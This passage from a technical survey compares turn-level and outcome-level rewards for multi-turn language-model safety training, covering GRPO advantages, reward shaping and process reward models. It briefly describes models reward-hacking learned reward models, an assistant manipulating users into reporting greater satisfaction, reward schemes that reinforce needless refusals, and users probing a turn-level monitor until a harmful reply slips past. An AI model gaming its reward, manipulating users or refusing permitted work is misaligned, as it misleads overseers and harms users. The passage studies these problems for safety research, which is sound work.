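The drawback is noise. Suppose *a* leads to a safe ending 70% of the time and *a*′ 50% of the time, with a score of 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. If each reply is continued once, *a* scores higher in 35% of comparisons, *a*′ scores higher in 15%, and they tie in the other half. These errors average out over many comparisons if the continuations are a fair sample. But *MTSA* builds its training pairs from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring continuations. This exaggerates differences, because even if two replies are equally good, one of them will usually have had a luckier continuation.

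According to Zhang, a comparison of this kind gives an unbiased estimate only if both replies start from the same restored state and the conversations are continued and scored in the same way. This is fairly easy with a simulated user, because a program can restore the transcript and the user's instructions. However, the estimate is specific to that simulated user. A redirection that satisfies a simulated manipulator might not satisfy a real one, so the reply's measured value could be wrong for real users.

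### How scores pass between turns

Once every reply has a score, the developer has to decide how much each reply's reward should also depend on the scores of later replies. The usual tool is the discounted return, in which *γ* sets how much later scores count. Suppose a model gives three good replies, scored +1 each, and then a bad one, scored −1. If *γ* = 1, the returns are 2, 1, 0 and −1, so the bad ending cancels all the credit for the reply just before it. If *γ* = 0.5, they are 1.625, 1.25, 0.5 and −1. If *γ* = 0, each reply's return is just its own score.

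For TurnGate, Shen and colleagues first normalize the scores within each group and then work backwards from the last turn:

*A*ₜ = *R*ₜ + *γλA*ₜ₊₁.

*A*ₜ is the advantage at turn *t*, *R*ₜ is the normalized score, and *λ* is another number between 0 and 1 that reduces how much later scores affect earlier turns. After the last turn, *A* is zero.

Passing scores back helps when early replies cause later ones. In the argument about traffic lights, the partial concession at turn 3 scored 0.5 and the collapse at turn 4 scored 0. A model that held firm at both turns would have scored 1 and 1. If each reply is judged only on its own score, the concession loses half a point. With *γ* = 1, it loses 1.5 points, because its return is 0.5 instead of 2. But if the later failure had nothing to do with the earlier reply, passing its score back only adds noise.

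Ding and colleagues give a small example in which early mistakes did matter. They tested four points in one failed household task, each time blocking the model's original action at that point and letting it continue 50 times from there. The model completed the task in 24% of continuations from the earliest point, then 16%, 10% and 0% from the later ones. Their method therefore penalizes an action more when more wasted steps follow it.

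Training each turn on its own score alone removes these links. The model is then not rewarded for accepting a slightly worse score now to get a better position later, or for avoiding a reply that looks good but causes problems in later turns. Wei and colleagues tested a version of PPO that splits each conversation into separate one-turn training examples. With judged turn scores, models trained this way answered 29.3% of questions correctly on average over seven datasets, compared with 44.7% when training kept the conversations whole. The split models often scored well on individual turns but poorly on the final answer. Short-sighted turn scores can't fully explain the lower accuracy, because splitting also reduced accuracy from 43.2% to 33.5% when the reward came only from the final answer.

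### Adding the scores up

Another option is to add up a rollout's turn scores and train every reply on the total. Suppose that in the four-rollout example, the model scores +1 for answering each of the three harmless requests, +1 for refusing the harmful one, and −1 for each wrong choice.

| Rollout | Turn scores | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (refuses everything) | −1, −1, −1, +1 | −2 | −1.61 |
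| B (answers everything) | +1, +1, +1, −1 | +2 | +0.23 |
| C (answers everything) | +1, +1, +1, −1 | +2 | +0.23 |
| D (refuses only the harmful request) | +1, +1, +1, +1 | +4 | +1.15 |

Training now discourages A's early refusals, which the outcome-level reward encouraged. But B and C, which comply with the harmful request, score better than A, which never does harm. At turn 4, complying receives +0.23 in both B and C, while refusing receives −1.61 in A and +1.15 in D, so on balance, training on this group pushes the model toward complying.

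A larger penalty for complying at the decisive turn can reverse this ranking. In a conversation of *T* turns where only the last request is harmful, refusing everything scores 1 − (*T* − 1) = 2 − *T*. Answering everything scores (*T* − 1) − *M*, where *M* is the penalty. Refusing everything comes out ahead only if

*M* > 2*T* − 3.

The penalty must exceed 5 in a four-turn conversation and 37 in a twenty-turn one. A penalty large enough for short conversations can therefore be too small for long ones, even though the harm at the end is the same.

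Making the penalty very large isn't safe either, because it lowers the group mean. In this group, any *M* above 2 makes training favour refusal at turn 4, because D's high total also counts towards refusing. Once *M* exceeds 8, A's total of −2 is above the mean, so training again reinforces its three needless refusals. The exact limits depend on which rollouts are in the group.

Adding up the scores causes these problems, and comparing the replies turn by turn avoids them. At turn 4 each return is just that reply's own score, so the refusals in A and D get an advantage of +1 and the compliance in B and C gets −1. At each earlier turn, answering is still favored overall, even with *γ* = 1 and a penalty of only 1.

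Strictly, such a comparison should use replies to the same history, and after the first turn the four rollouts have different histories. Wei and colleagues deal with this by sampling a new group of replies at every turn from one shared history. They normalize each turn's scores, and the final score, within its own group. The advantage at turn *k* of *K* is then

*A*ₖ + *αA*ₖ₊₁ + … + *α*^(*K*−*k*)*A*ₒ,

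where *A*ₒ is the advantage from the final score and *α* plays the role of *γ*. This requires *G*^(*K*−1) rollouts for groups of size *G*. For two turns that is the same number as ordinary GRPO, but for four turns and groups of sixteen it is 4,096. All rollouts in a group must also have the same number of turns.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. The extra reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ must have the form

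*F*(*s*, *s*′) = *γΦ*(*s*′) − *Φ*(*s*).

*Φ*, the potential, is any function that gives each state a number. Adding rewards of this form is called potential-based reward shaping.

To see why the best policy stays the same, add up the discounted extra rewards over a conversation of *T* turns. The potential of every state in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of these cancel. What remains is

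*γ*^*T* *Φ*(*s*ₑ) − *Φ*(*s*₁),

where *s*₁ is the starting state and *s*ₑ the state at the end. In conversations of finite length, the potential at the end has to be zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. The extra rewards then total −*Φ*(*s*₁), whatever the model does. The same holds from any later point, so no choice of reply gains or loses relative to another. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, notes that this applies to every policy, so nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

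Klassen illustrates the alternative with a simulated bicycle that has to reach a goal. The bicycle loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for arriving. If the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal and no penalty for steps away from it, riding in circles earns more than arriving. This happened to researchers in 1998 in a more complicated simulation, where the bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal prevents the circling, because every step away loses the same 3 points.

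Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of extra reward can make a worse policy the best one, unless the designer knows more about the environment. A particular reward of another form may still be harmless, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

A natural potential for a conversation is the estimated chance that it will end safely. Suppose this chance is 0.5 at the start of rollout A and rises to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 after its three refusals. With *γ* = 1, the shaped rewards for the first three turns are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The last turn gets the final score minus the latest potential, 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The total is 0.5, which is the final score of 1 minus the starting potential. B's final score is 0, so its total would be 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. A's total is still one point higher than B's, as it was before shaping.

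*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes the same construction for mathematical proofs, where the signal is positive for valid steps and negative at the first error. This construction connects the theorem to the estimates in the previous sections, because the change in value across a reply is a difference of potentials.

The example also shows a limitation of shaping. A's needless refusals get positive rewards because they make a safe ending more likely. Shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, so it doesn't add a penalty for needless refusals if the original reward has none, and A and D still tie.

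Ordinary safety scores, such as +1 for each safe reply and −1 for each unsafe one, don't have the required form because the potential must be zero at the end of the conversation. The sum of the scores so far can be computed from the transcript, so it could serve as the potential, and each score would then equal the change in potential. But the last turn would have to subtract the whole sum to bring the potential back to zero. In practice developers don't subtract it, so the total depends on what happened along the way.

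Keeping the points can change which policy is best. In the four-rollout example this is an improvement, because D now beats A. But no theorem guarantees that the weights are right, so the developer has to check them. Scoring every safe reply also gives more total reward in a longer conversation. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that such repeated bonuses can favour longer attempts or delay their end, which matters if the model's replies affect how long the user stays.

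Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. With ordinary GRPO, shaping has no effect if the program sums the shaped rewards without discounting. All rollouts in a group start from the same state, so every total shifts by the same −*Φ*(*s*₁), and subtracting the group mean removes the shift. Shaping can help only if different turns can receive different advantages.

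### Tests on tool-using agents

The clearest comparisons between turn-level and outcome-level credit come from agents, where a program can often check both the steps and the final answer. Wei and colleagues used GRPO to train three versions of Qwen2.5-7B to answer trivia questions in two turns, first searching Wikipedia and then answering.

| Reward | Search score (maximum 0.5) | Exactly correct answers |
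|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 0.093 | 4.7% |
| Final answer only | 0 | 0% |
| Turn scores and final score, added up | 0.372 | 33.5% |
| Separate credit for each turn | 0.393 | 50.1% |

The score of zero with a reward only for the final answer means that training broke down, since the model stopped using the search tool successfully and did worse than before training. This is evidence of instability, which a better-tuned run might well have avoided. The difference between 33.5% and 50.1% is better evidence about credit assignment, because both versions used scores for the search and the answer but assigned credit differently.

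Turn-level rewards helped much less with PPO. On the seven datasets, judged turn scores raised average accuracy from 43.2% to 44.7%. PPO's critic may already provide some of the benefit that turn scores provide for GRPO.

Jung and colleagues tested credit from continuations on household tasks, online shopping and question answering. A judge compares successful and failed attempts and selects up to four consecutive turns in a successful attempt that may explain its success. The agent then continues eight times from just before those turns and eight times from just after them. If the success rate is higher after them, the training program adds the difference to the advantage of those turns. The judge selects the turns to test but doesn't set their credit. The table shows average scores over the three tasks.

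| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with a matching number of extra rollouts | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| GRPO plus a judge's score for each action | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| GRPO plus credit from continuations | 59.4 | 64.4 |

Extra rollouts alone didn't help, so the gain doesn't come simply from more sampling. Crediting each reply based on its continuations also worked better than having a judge score the reply directly, although both methods used the same judge model. The reported spread comes from three evaluation runs, so it probably understates how much the results would vary across training runs.

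Eight continuations on each side give a rough estimate. If the success rate is near 50%, the difference between the two sides has a standard error of about 25 percentage points. The method also ignores negative differences, so a useless stretch of turns sometimes earns a bonus by luck but never a penalty. The choice of turns is therefore important. When Jung and colleagues chose turns at random instead of using the judge for the 4B model, the average score was 59.7, no better than ordinary GRPO.

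## What mathematical reasoning has shown about rewarding steps

Mathematics has the longest record of experiments on rewarding the steps of a language model's work. The model solves a problem in written steps, so a developer can give feedback on each step or only on the final answer, which a program can usually check. Many of the results often cited in favour of step-level feedback concern choosing among finished solutions rather than training a model.

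### The first comparison

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They measured two error rates. The *final-answer error* is the share of test problems the model gets wrong. The *trace error* is the share of correctly answered problems whose written solution contains at least one faulty step. Human raters estimated the trace error from 200 such problems per model.

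For outcome feedback, the model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers trained it on those that reached the right answer, for up to five rounds. For process feedback, they trained the model to imitate complete solutions written by people. Each model then attempted every test problem 96 times and gave its most common answer. The final answer was wrong on 23.5% of problems with outcome feedback and 22.3% with process feedback. With 1,319 test problems, each figure has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

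The trace error was 19.8% with outcome feedback and 11.4% with process feedback. In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day and the question is how many he uses in two days. A model trained on final answers got the correct answer, 12, after writing that "there are 2 days in a day". Training on final answers rewards this solution as much as one with correct reasoning.

The difference in trace error is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The trace errors are 7.9% and 4.8% if a mistake counts only when both raters see it, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one rater is enough. The process-trained model also saw much more text per problem, with hundreds of tokens of worked solution compared with one to four tokens of answer for the outcome-trained model. Some of the improvement may therefore come from copying well-written solutions, which a developer of a safety reward usually doesn't have,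 rather than from the kind of feedback.

### Two reward models that turned out alike

Uesato and colleagues also trained two reward models, both of which score every step of a solution. The process reward model (PRM) learned from human labels marking the first major mistake in each solution. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and everything after it counted as incorrect. The outcome reward model (ORM) learned only from final answers, so every step counted as correct if the answer was right and incorrect if it was wrong.

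The outcome reward model is trained on labels that copy the solution's final outcome to every step, like a broadcast reward. Its score at each step estimates the chance that the solution will end with the right answer. The process reward model's score estimates the chance that the solution contains no major mistake so far.

Although the ORM was trained only on outcome labels, its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally. Copying each solution's outcome to its steps can teach the model to recognise sound steps because faulty steps are more common in solutions that fail, so across many solutions the labels help distinguish sound steps from faulty ones. But this depends on faulty steps rarely leading to correct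 answers, and the researchers warn that it may not hold outside mathematics.

They then used the reward models to choose the best of 96 solutions, and to train the model further by having it imitate the solutions or steps that the reward model scored highest. All the models in the table had first learned to imitate human solutions. The trace errors are for the solutions chosen from 96.

| Further training | Final-answer error, single solution | Reward model choosing | Final-answer error, chosen from 96 | Trace error |
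|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| None | 41.1% | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| On correct final answers | 35.0% | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| On ORM scores | 31.2% | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| On PRM scores | 34.4% | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Choosing among 96 solutions reduced the error far more than any of the training did, but the model then has to write 96 solutions to every question it answers in use. The PRM could also be used to decide when to give no answer. When the model skipped the 30% of problems on which the PRM was least confident, the error on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

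The table shows no advantage for training on step labels over training on ORM scores. The two models did about equally well when choosing from 96 solutions, and for single solutions the one trained on ORM scores had the lower error. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. The researchers had only 9,856 step labels, from 1,560 solutions, to train the PRM, so they started it from the ORM's parameters, which made the two reward models more alike. The search also differed. With the ORM, the model wrote 96 complete solutions and learned from the best, while with the PRM it wrote 96 versions of each step and continued from the best one.

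### Choosing among finished solutions

PRMs have their strongest results in selecting among candidate solutions. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces this use to Lightman and colleagues (2023), whose raters checked solutions step by step. Their data set, PRM800K, contains 800,000 human step labels, about eighty times as many as Uesato and colleagues had. The problems came from MATH, a harder collection than GSM8K. The PRM picked correct solutions significantly more often than an ORM did, and it picked a correct one for 78% of problems in a representative part of the test set.

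This result does not match the near-tie on GSM8K, and the two experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause. One likely explanation is the larger label set. Another is that harder problems need longer solutions, and a single score for a longer solution gives less information about any one step.

Researchers have since also used PRMs while a solution is being written. Zheng and colleagues describe how a search program can use a PRM to score several partial solutions, drop the weak ones and continue the rest. An ORM trained only on finished solutions is less suited to this, though one that scores every step, like Uesato and colleagues', could do it.

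A PRM used to select solutions doesn't necessarily need human labels. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained one from the probabilities that a general language model assigns to a plus sign for "correct" and a minus sign for "incorrect" after each step. Using this PRM to choose among 256 solutions from a small Llama model was up to 6.9 percentage points more accurate than taking the most common answer. The PRM was also up to 15 points more accurate at finding the first faulty step than the general language model's direct judgements.

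When a PRM is used only to select among solutions, the model writing them doesn't change, so overrating a bad solution produces one wrong answer. In training, the same error makes the model more likely to write whatever the PRM overrates. A reward model can therefore be accurate enough for selection and still be a poor training signal.

### Training on step scores

Training models with PRM scores as rewards has had mixed results. Zheng and colleagues describe early successes such as Math-Shepherd, which trained a PRM on automatically labelled steps and then used its scores as rewards in PPO. But *VeriGate* (2026) concludes that using PRM scores as the main reward is problematic because models learn to exploit the PRM's errors.

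Gadetsky and colleagues found that training against a process reward model (PRM) that had learned from human labels soon led to reward hacking. Their unsupervised PRM, trained on the same solutions without the labels, led to reward hacking less often and less severely. For one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training with the unsupervised PRM produced 4% higher accuracy than rewarding correct final answers. Training a PRM on human labels evidently doesn't guarantee a more robust reward.

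DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, decided against PRMs for its reasoning model R1 after unsuccessful attempts to use them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that learned reward models are open to reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining them takes substantial computing power and complicates the process. The company instead trained a first version, R1-Zero, using GRPO and two simple rules that rewarded a correct final answer and the required format for the reasoning and answer. R1-Zero received no feedback on individual steps, yet its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

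DeepSeek's objection also applied to outcome reward models, and the company used neither these nor process reward models for reasoning tasks. It was mainly choosing between a learned reward and a rule, and rules are much easier to write for final answers than for steps. Rewarding steps also requires deciding which one is wrong. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that finding the first faulty step remains difficult on recent benchmarks.

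Safety has no equivalent of an answer key, and DeepSeek used a learned reward model for it. The company trained this model on replies to 106,000 prompts, with each reply labeled "safe" or "unsafe", and the model scored the whole response, including the written reasoning. The last stage of R1's training lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. R1's success with outcome rewards is therefore weak evidence that a judge's verdict on the end of a conversation would work as well. The closest counterpart in safety training to checking against an answer key is the rule of Ma and colleagues, which compares the model's stated decision with a known label.

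Reasoning models still learn mainly from outcomes. Gadetsky and colleagues write that the most popular training frameworks give a single reward for the entire response. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that in mathematics and programming, a program usually compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. For tasks without such checks, developers use learned reward models and judges, whose scores are only proxies for what they want.

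### When outcome labels contain enough information

An outcome reward can be hard to learn from because it contains too little information or because the training method uses that information badly. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that under certain conditions outcome labels are nearly as informative as step labels.

They consider a fixed set of *n* recorded attempts, each *H* steps long. Every step has a true reward *r*(*s*, *a*), which depends on the state *s* and the action *a*, but the learner sees only the total *R* for each attempt. The learner then looks for a step reward *r̂* whose totals match the observed ones, by minimizing

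Σ over attempts (Σₕ *r̂*(*s*ₕ, *a*ₕ) − *R*)².

It can use *r̂* in place of the missing step labels. The danger is that errors can cancel. If *r̂* is half a point too high at one step and half a point too low at the next, the total is still right.

The theorem limits how much damage this can do. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the error in the estimated total reward of a policy *π* is at most proportional to

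*H*^(3/2) √(*C* log(*M*/*δ*) / *n*).

*M* is the number of candidate reward functions. *C* measures how well the recorded attempts cover what *π* does. It is the largest ratio, across all combinations of state and action, of the probability that *π* reaches a combination to the probability that the recorded policy reached it.

Learning from step labels also requires a reasonably small *C*. The extra data needed to learn from outcome labels is therefore at most polynomial in *H*, whereas earlier analyses had suggested it could be exponential. That can still be a large increase, because the number of attempts must grow with *H*³ to keep the bound the same. If nothing else changes, twenty steps require 125 times as many attempts as four.

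The proof relies on the *Markov property*, which means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Suppose many routes lead to the same state. The later steps don't depend on which route was taken, so if the errors in *r̂* before that state differed between routes, the errors after it couldn't cancel them all, and some totals would be wrong. A constant error before the state can remain if an opposite error after it cancels it.

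A simple game shows how much the coverage condition matters. Suppose a player goes left or right at each of twenty moves, the position after each move is the same either way, and the recorded player chose at random. A policy that always goes left takes each action with probability 1, compared with 1/2 in the recordings, so *C* = 2. But the recorded player had only a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of going left all twenty times. A guarantee that depended on covering whole sequences would need a million times more data, while the theorem needs only a factor of 2.

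### Whether manipulative conversations meet the conditions

In a conversation, the state is normally the whole transcript, and once two transcripts differ, they never become the same again. If the model chooses between two replies at each of twenty turns, the last state records all the earlier choices, so *C* is again about a million. Jia and colleagues make this point about language models that add each new token to the context. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee is of little use.

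Learning from turn labels depends on the same coverage, so this doesn't show that they would do better. The theorem gives little assurance for either turn-level or outcome-level rewards. Training may work much better than the bound implies, though, because language models generalize between similar transcripts, which a ratio of exact probabilities doesn't account for.

A shorter description of the state could restore the guarantee if it contained everything that affects later replies and rewards. When a user pressures a model to abandon a correct answer, the model's current position and the arguments made so far might nearly be enough. When a user spreads a harmful request over many messages, the description would have to include everything the user has learned, because one more harmless-looking detail might be the last one they need.

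Another condition is that the outcome must equal the sum of the step rewards. If the outcome score depends only on whether the last reply is safe, this condition holds with a reward of zero at every earlier turn. Outcome labels then lose no information about the objective, but the objective ignores any earlier harm. If a conversation counts as safe only when every reply is safe, one unsafe reply and three unsafe replies get the same score, so adding up a penalty for each unsafe reply gives the wrong total. A developer can fix this by giving −1 at the turn that makes the conversation unsafe and 0 everywhere else. But identifying that turn requires knowing what the model has already disclosed, so the state must again include the conversation history.

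The theorem also assumes recorded data, whereas GRPO keeps generating new conversations. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to a learner that gathers its own data. Under a similar coverage condition, its method needs only about *H* times as many attempts with outcome rewards as a standard method needs with step rewards.

But Chen and colleagues also construct problems where the difference is exponential, even though each attempt has only two steps and the learner knows how actions change the state. The reward depends on *d* unknown numbers. About *d*²/*ε*² attempts are enough to come within *ε* of the best policy with step rewards, but the number grows exponentially with *d* when the learner sees only the total. They prove this by showing that the outcome-only version is as hard as a known problem in which nearly every attempt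 scores equally badly. A manipulation that always succeeds creates a similar difficulty, since every rollout scores zero. Outcome-level training may therefore be difficult even when conversations are short.

The methods in these proofs estimate a separate reward for each step, while GRPO gives every step the same advantage, so the results don't describe what GRPO achieves with an outcome reward. Jia and colleagues infer that any practical gap between the two kinds of feedback probably comes from the training methods. Wei and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment fits this explanation, since two of their versions received the same scores and the one with separate credit for each turn did much better.

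### Scoring progress instead of the chance of success

Developers can turn outcome labels into step scores by estimating the chance of success after each step. Jia and colleagues prove that even perfect estimates can produce the wrong policy when used directly as rewards.

Suppose a conversation has two turns left, and the model can start with reply A or reply B. After A, the conversation ends safely 60% of the time whatever the model does next. After B, it ends safely 20% of the time if the model gives its usual second reply, but 90% of the time if it gives a better one. The best plan is B followed by the better reply.

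Adding up the chances of success after each step gives 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A and 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 for the best plan, so training favours A. Scoring each step by how much it changes the chance of success avoids this mistake. If the chance of success was 0.5 at the start, A earns 0.1 + 0 = 0.1, while the best plan earns −0.3 + 0.7 = 0.4.

A reply's advantage under the current policy is how much it changes the chance of success. Jia and colleagues prove that using the advantage under any policy, even a poor one, as the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The terms cancel as they do in potential-based shaping. The result matters for PRMs because many learn from estimates of whether a solution will succeed. Such a PRM can rank solutions well and still mislead a model trained on the sum of its scores.

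### How a conversation differs from a proof

A checker can judge a step in a proof by reading the problem and the earlier steps, and the verdict doesn't depend on who asked for the proof. In a conversation, a harmless reply can become harmful when combined with earlier ones, as with the theatre assistant's answers about the play. A judge has to decide when the answers add up to a disclosure, even though there may be no single reply that looks like a mistake.

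The decisive turn in a conversation is the closest match to the first major mistake in a solution. Uesato and colleagues told their raters to mark a step if it was incorrect or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right solution. A model can correct a bad step in a proof, but it can't take back dangerous information the user has already read. The comparison with mathematics fits better when a user pressures a model to abandon a correct answer. A judge can compare every reply with the truth, and the model can withdraw a concession in the next turn, though the user may already have acted on it.

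A good ending is also weaker evidence about the earlier steps in conversations than in mathematics. About 39% of Jamil and Schmitt's medical conversations that ended safely contained an earlier unsafe reply, compared with trace errors of 3.4% to 19.8% in the mathematical experiments. The tasks and models are too different for an exact comparison, but a safe ending is clearly poor evidence that the earlier replies were safe.

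Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model (ORM) learned to recognise sound steps from outcomes alone, but they expected feedback on outcomes and feedback on steps to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting greater satisfaction. An ORM for conversations would therefore be less likely to learn turn-level safety from outcomes alone.

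A conversation also has a second speaker, whose aims the model can't see. Yang and colleagues call conversations *partially observed* because the model knows what the user has written but not everything that determines what happens next. The same transcript could come from a curious theatregoer or from someone determined to learn the ending. The best reply may differ between them, whereas the validity of a proof step doesn't depend on who asked for the proof.

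The second speaker in a conversation also affects selection. A developer could use a turn-level scorer to choose among candidate replies, or a monitor such as TurnGate to block harmful ones. This avoids training the model against the scores, but a manipulative user can still try different messages until one gets a harmful reply past the scorer. The good record of PRMs in selecting mathematical solutions doesn't show how well a scorer would withstand this, because no one was trying to mislead the PRMs.

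Uesato and colleagues give a separate argument for feedback on individual actions when a model deals with people. An assistant rewarded for total user satisfaction can increase its reward by making users easier to satisfy. If each reply is rewarded only for its own score, as with *γ* = 0, the assistant gains nothing from changing the user's later behaviour, but it also gets no credit for persuading a user to drop a harmful request. Counting later scores towards earlier replies restores that credit, but it also restores the incentive to influence the user in any other way that raises the scores.

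## What the labels cost

An outcome-level reward requires one verdict per conversation, and a turn-level reward requires one per reply. Estimating the value of each reply from continuations of the conversation takes far more work than either, because every continuation needs new replies, new user messages and its own verdict.

### A count for 10,000 conversations

Suppose a developer has 10,000 conversations of four turns each.

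| Labels | Further replies | Further user messages | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict on each ending | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| A verdict on each reply | 0 | 0 | 40,000 |
| Eight continuations after each of the first three replies | 480,000 | 480,000 | 240,000 |

A continuation needs three more replies to reach the end of the conversation if it starts after the first reply, two if it starts after the second, and one if it starts after the third. One continuation from each point takes six replies in total, so eight from each take 48 replies and 24 verdicts per conversation. The fourth reply needs no continuation because the ordinary verdict on the ending already gives its value.

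With *n* continuations from each point in a conversation of *T* turns, the developer needs *nT*(*T* − 1)/2 further replies and *n*(*T* − 1) verdicts. The number of further replies therefore grows with the square of the conversation's length. It is 12 times the number of replies in the original conversations at four turns, and 76 times, or 15.2 million, at twenty turns.

When a judge scores each reply separately, the amount of reading also grows faster than the number of replies, because the judge needs the earlier conversation as context. Judging four replies means reading 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 turns instead of 4, and judging twenty means reading 210 instead of 20. A developer can avoid this by having the judge label every reply in one reading, but then the judge knows how the conversation ended when it scores the early replies.

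### Sampled continuations in mathematics

Researchers on mathematical reasoning met this problem first, because human step labels such as those in PRM800K are expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li et al., 2023) labelled steps without human raters. A small model finished each partial solution eight times, and a program compared the final answers with the known one. A step got a "hard" label of 1 if at least one continuation reached the right answer, and 0 otherwise. The alternative "soft" label was the share of continuations that did. *Math-Shepherd* labelled about 440,000 solutions this way.

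The researchers marked 160 steps by hand to check the labels. With four continuations per step from a larger model, the hard labels were right 86% of the time, but more continuations made them less accurate. A faulty step is labeled correct if at least one continuation recovers from it. If each continuation has a 10% chance of recovering, a faulty step passes 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% with eight. Soft labels don't have this problem, and they moved closer to the human labels as the number of continuations grew.

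The labels were good enough to be useful in training. PPO with step scores raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% for PPO with an outcome reward model. On the harder MATH problems, step scores raised accuracy from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for outcome rewards. The gain over outcome rewards was about two points on each, but Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* that collecting step labels this way takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome reward model.

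Labeling takes fewer tests when the program looks only for the first error, which is all a PRM needs. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how OmegaPRM finds that error by binary search. The program samples continuations from the middle of a failed solution. If any of them succeeds, the program looks for the error in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. A ten-step solution then needs at most four tests instead of ten.

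The same search could find the decisive turn of a conversation, since a user who has enough information at one turn still has it at the next. Five checks would be enough for twenty turns. The search would work less well when a user argues against a correct answer. The model can concede, recover and concede again, so there may be no single point that separates good replies from bad ones.

### Continuations compared with a judge

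In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team tested how much accuracy sampled labels lose. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once by sampling eight continuations per step and once with a judge that read each step. They trained one PRM on each set of labels and a third on PRM800K's human labels. Each PRM then had to find the first faulty step in new solutions or report that there was none. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the PRM's accuracy on faulty solutions and on correct ones.

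| Source of labels | Solutions | F1, easiest problems (GSM8K) | F1, hardest problems (Omni-MATH) | F1, average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human raters | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Continuations did best on the easiest problems and worst on the hardest. On a hard problem, the model that writes the continuations often fails even from a correct step, so the step gets a bad label. On the hardest set, the PRM trained on continuations accepted only 54.4% of the fully correct solutions, while the one trained on the judge's labels accepted 95.4%. The comparison with human raters is less direct because they labelled different solutions.

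The ranking reversed when the PRMs had to choose the best of eight solutions. The PRM trained on continuations averaged 65.9%, the one trained on the judge's labels 65.3% and the one trained on human labels 64.9%. All three did slightly worse than taking the most common answer. A PRM can choose well by recognising likely final answers, even if it is poor at finding errors. This also helps explain why the automatic labels in *Math-Shepherd* beat PRM800K, since that comparison also tested choosing among finished solutions.

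The Qwen team improved its labels by keeping only solutions for which the judge and the continuations put the error at the same step. About 40% of the data remained, and a PRM trained on it was about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels. This reduces the amount of training but not the amount of labeling, because the developer still has to produce both sets of labels before filtering.

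Zhang and colleagues point out that a continuation estimates the chance of future success, while a process reward model should assess whether the present step is correct. For safety, the better source of labels therefore depends on what the developer wants to measure. Continuations directly estimate how a reply affects the ending, which credit assignment requires. But they are a poor test of whether the reply itself was safe, since a model can give dangerous advice at turn 2 and still end the conversation safely.

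### Step scores from outcome labels

Yuan and colleagues found a way to get step scores without labelling any steps. Their reward model is a language model that scores a complete solution *y* as

*R*(*y*) = *β* log(*q*(*y*)/*q*₀(*y*)),

where *q* is the probability that the reward model assigns to the solution, *q*₀ is the probability under a fixed reference model, and *β* is a constant. Training uses only outcome labels, and adjusts *q* so that correct solutions score high and incorrect ones low. The probability of a solution is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm turns *R* into a sum over tokens. The score of a step is the part of the sum that comes from its own tokens.

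These partial sums have a meaning. Take all the ways the reference model might finish a partial solution, and average the ratio *q*/*q*₀ over them. The probabilities that *q* assigns to the possible endings sum to one, so the average equals the ratio for the part already written. The running total after any step is therefore

*β* log(average of *e*^(*R*/*β*) over possible endings),

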